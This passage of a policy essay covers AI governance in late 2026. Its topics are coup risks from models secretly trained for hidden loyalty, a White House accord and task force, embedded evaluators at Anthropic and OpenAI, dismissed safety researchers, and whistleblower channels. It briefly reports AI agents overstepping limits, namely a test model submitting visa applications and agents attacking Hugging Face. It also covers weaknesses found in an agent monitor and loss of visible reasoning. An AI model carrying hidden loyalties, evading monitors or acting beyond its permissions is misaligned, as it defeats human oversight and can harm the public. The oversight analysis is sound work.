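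"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three dangers that could let a small group seize power. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and it would behave normally until it had a chance to help them. Or a few people could have sole access to a model far better than anyone else's at cyber attacks, weapons design and strategy. A classified government project makes this last danger worse, because the people who would object do not know what the model can do.

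The first proposed safeguards are rules that models should refuse to help anyone seize power illegally and that nobody should be able to give a model a hidden loyalty. Outside auditors would search for such loyalties and check how developers and governments enforce the rules. Governments would buy military AI from several developers, and no single official would direct too much of it. Other parts of government would also get capable AI, so that a legislature could check an executive's claims.

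This argument concerns systems more capable than today's, and nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind. Armed forces still need people to fuel aircraft and guard buildings. But if a government replaces most of those people with AI before it adopts safeguards, the officials who would have to accept the safeguards may no longer need anyone's consent.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic makes the first safeguard legally awkward, because training a model to refuse to help with a coup would fit the court's definition of manipulation. Such a refusal need not conflict with an "any lawful use" clause, since a coup is unlawful. But a model may have to judge whether an order is lawful from a few lines of text, and an official planning a coup would describe it as an emergency measure. The safest solution would be for the government to require and test the refusal, so that no one could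 treat it as a supplier's private veto.

Supporters of government control reply that voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of OpenAI. Thayer's objection to a company's private veto depends on this point. Even the company accepts part of the argument. When Trump signed his June 2026 order on model testing, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that safety frameworks should come from "democratic institutions" (Fortune, 2026). Company executives could also abuse AI themselves. Davidson and his colleagues include them among the possible plotters, and if an executive had hidden a loyalty in a model's weights, every copy the government received would contain it. An authority therefore has a good democratic reason to demand the training records.

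The reply is convincing about who should set policy, but it is a much weaker reason to do without outside checks, because voters can't punish a misuse they never hear about. A government is more accountable than a private company if it lets inspectors, legislators and judges see how it uses AI. If it classifies the system and dismisses the inspector, elections are the only check left, and an official with sole control of a very persuasive model might be able to influence those too.

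### What the government promised in late 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had taken over the developer xAI. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, the companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes the companies' promise to work to ensure their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

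On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

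According to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the Force first acted after a test model at Anthropic submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents. On 15 October the Force adopted its charter, which *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) was the first to report.

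*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends around 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026) adds that the Force is to examine how companies report breaches and what the government could do better under its existing powers. The first meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

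On 3 December, members of the Force met the six companies and agreed dates for the accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reported this the next day, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the details from a White House statement. The table separates what existed in early December from what was still to come, and includes the reserve of outside experts that NSPM-11 ordered in June.

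| Arrangement | In place | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies have signed | Internal safety team and outside auditor by 31 December; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Board committees | Agreement to have them | Companies "will aim" to hold a first meeting by 31 January 2027 |
| Super Intelligence Force | Leaders, charter and meetings | Recommendations on the government's role by about 12 February 2027 |
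| Incident reporting | A warning to companies to report quickly | An early-warning system, which Michael is to build |
| Reserve of experts | An order to begin setting it up by 3 October | Experts with clearances who are ready to start work |

Any company could hire an auditor by 31 December, but the auditor would not yet know exactly what to audit. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the controls are supposed to cover "critical areas" that nobody had fully defined by the December meeting. Each company also has a month to hire its auditor before the minimum standards are due. Because the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor will have an incentive to keep its business.

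The accord puts duties on developers but not on the officials who use their models. The Force could fill this gap, but its leaders run agencies that buy or use AI, and they report to the president. Michael is an especially awkward choice to build the reporting system because he wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. A developer with a serious fault to report may wonder whether he will use the report as evidence against it.

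The reserve of experts could give officials some independent knowledge. The Army tried something similar in June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives, including one each from OpenAI and Meta, as part-time lieutenant colonels. They could advise generals while keeping their company jobs, which gave them a conflict of interest. A reserve of academics and retired engineers would have fewer conflicts but less recent knowledge. In either case, the experts would see a system only when an agency called them in, so the reserve could provide advice but would be a poor check on an agency that did not want it.

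### Independent experts inside the developer

Outside evaluators have usually had much less to work with than a company's own staff. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that these evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. In September 2026 Amodei proposed putting evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and Altman promised to do this at OpenAI.

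Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI had run a short trial that summer with METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. The terms come from two Reuters reports, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
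|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Two |
| Time | Began by 15 October 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 |
| Access | Company computers, offices and systems, much like Anthropic's own risk staff | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions | A broad summary only; OpenAI received the full 61 pages and could redact the summary |
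| Disputed redactions | METR may question them publicly | Evaluators could not disclose them on their own |

Anthropic's terms are better for the public, but METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (its internal design). Anthropic told staff that architecture has a high risk of leaking, and competitors would pay for it. Under the security rules that METR (2026) published in February, its researchers may read transcripts only from models they have permission to study. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys that year, but the key was only for public models, and METR believes they saw nothing sensitive.

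Only METR has this much access to Anthropic. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, can do narrow reviews and needs the company's approval to publish them.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison was unfavourable to Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks have rotating teams of examiners and processes that have been examined for decades, and that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up. Bank examiners also have legal powers, whereas METR has a contract with a company that chose it. But METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

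In OpenAI's summer trial, two people took three weeks to find a number of new weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's AI agents. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced further work with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models subvert their developers' controls. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

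The new terms improve on the summer's, since OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that access limited to each project falls short of Altman's promise. He is right about the promise, although a narrow review that reaches a firm conclusion can be more useful than general access for assessors who have too much to read.

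None of these arrangements lets an evaluator see a model after it moves to a government network. Anthropic's staff can't see Claude Gov's prompts, so METR's team can't either. To keep independent experts with the system, the receiving authority would have to let them into its offices, with clearances arranged months ahead. The authority would also control what they published. Congress could reduce that problem by giving the evaluators a right to send their full report to the intelligence and armed services committees. The committees would then have technical advice that did not come from the officials they oversee.

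### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

By 2 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over claims that they had mishandled confidential information, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (2026). A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of both sides.

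Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang wanted AI companies to preserve the "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Investigators had used it to find out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The researchers feared that new architectures would let models reason while writing less down. With OpenAI's permission, Balesni discussed a proposal to prevent this with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. On 1 September the technology site The Information published claims about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

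OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Its investigators suspected Greenblatt was the leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted app. Some had set their messages to disappear. OpenAI had not approved Signal for this use, though it says that was not the only reason for the dismissals. A company trying to trace a serious leak has good reason to be suspicious of deleted messages.

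The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies being the source.

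We can't tell whether the dismissals were fair without the messages or the investigators' findings. Even if they were fair, the lack of written reasons is a fault, because other employees can't tell which conversations are safe. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside evaluators. The dispute also shows a drawback of putting model architecture off limits, as Anthropic has with METR. The three were worried about architecture, so outside evaluators would have had trouble checking whether they were right.

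### What a cleared employee may report

Employees who work on a classified system face stricter limits on what they can say, and criminal penalties for exceeding them. Suppose a developer's engineer supports a model on a secret Pentagon network and discovers that officials have ignored a dangerous fault for months. The table shows whom she could tell.

| Recipient | What she may tell them | Main drawback |
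|---|---|---|
| A cleared manager, or the official who oversees the contract | Classified details they need for their work | They may have caused the delay |
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Classified details, through a secure channel | The Secretary may be able to stop the inquiry |
| Members of the relevant congressional committees | Classified details, by an approved route | In intelligence work, she has to go through an inspector general first |
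| An uncleared colleague, METR or a journalist | Unclassified information only | She could go to prison for revealing secrets |

A defence contractor may not dismiss or demote an employee for telling an approved recipient about a serious danger to public safety, gross mismanagement of the contract or a breach of law connected with it. If it does, the employee can complain to the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate, and can later sue. These rules don't cover contractors' work for intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency. Separate laws forbid reprisals against employees doing that work, but the employees would have to rely mainly on inspectors general to enforce them.

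Officials are forbidden to withdraw a whistleblower's security clearance to punish her for a lawful report. If they do, she can appeal within the agency and then ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general. The panel can recommend that the agency restore her clearance but can't order it to.

An intelligence employee who wants to tell Congress about an "urgent concern" first goes to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. The term covers serious abuses and breaches of law but not differences of opinion about policy. Our engineer would therefore do better to report a specific fault and the harm it could cause than to argue that the Pentagon should not use AI for targeting.

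The procedure works only if officials follow it. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department advised that it did not meet the definition of an "urgent concern". Congress received it only after the dispute became public, and Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. In September 2025 Hegseth told senior officers that there would be "no more anonymous complaints" in the military's inspector general system, which may deter employees who fear their commanders will identify them.

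The engineer could also challenge the secrecy. A presidential order forbids officials from classifying information to hide a breach of law or avoid embarrassment. It also lets people with authorised access dispute a classification. But she can't publish the information while officials consider her challenge, or after they reject it.

State law is unlikely to help an engineer at the developer who finds a fault in the system. A California law in force since January 2026 protects safety staff at frontier developers who report a catastrophic risk, but its definition of such a risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If the developer's contract ends, the engineer can still report what she saw and must keep the secrets she learned for life, but she can no longer check the system to see whether anyone fixed the fault.
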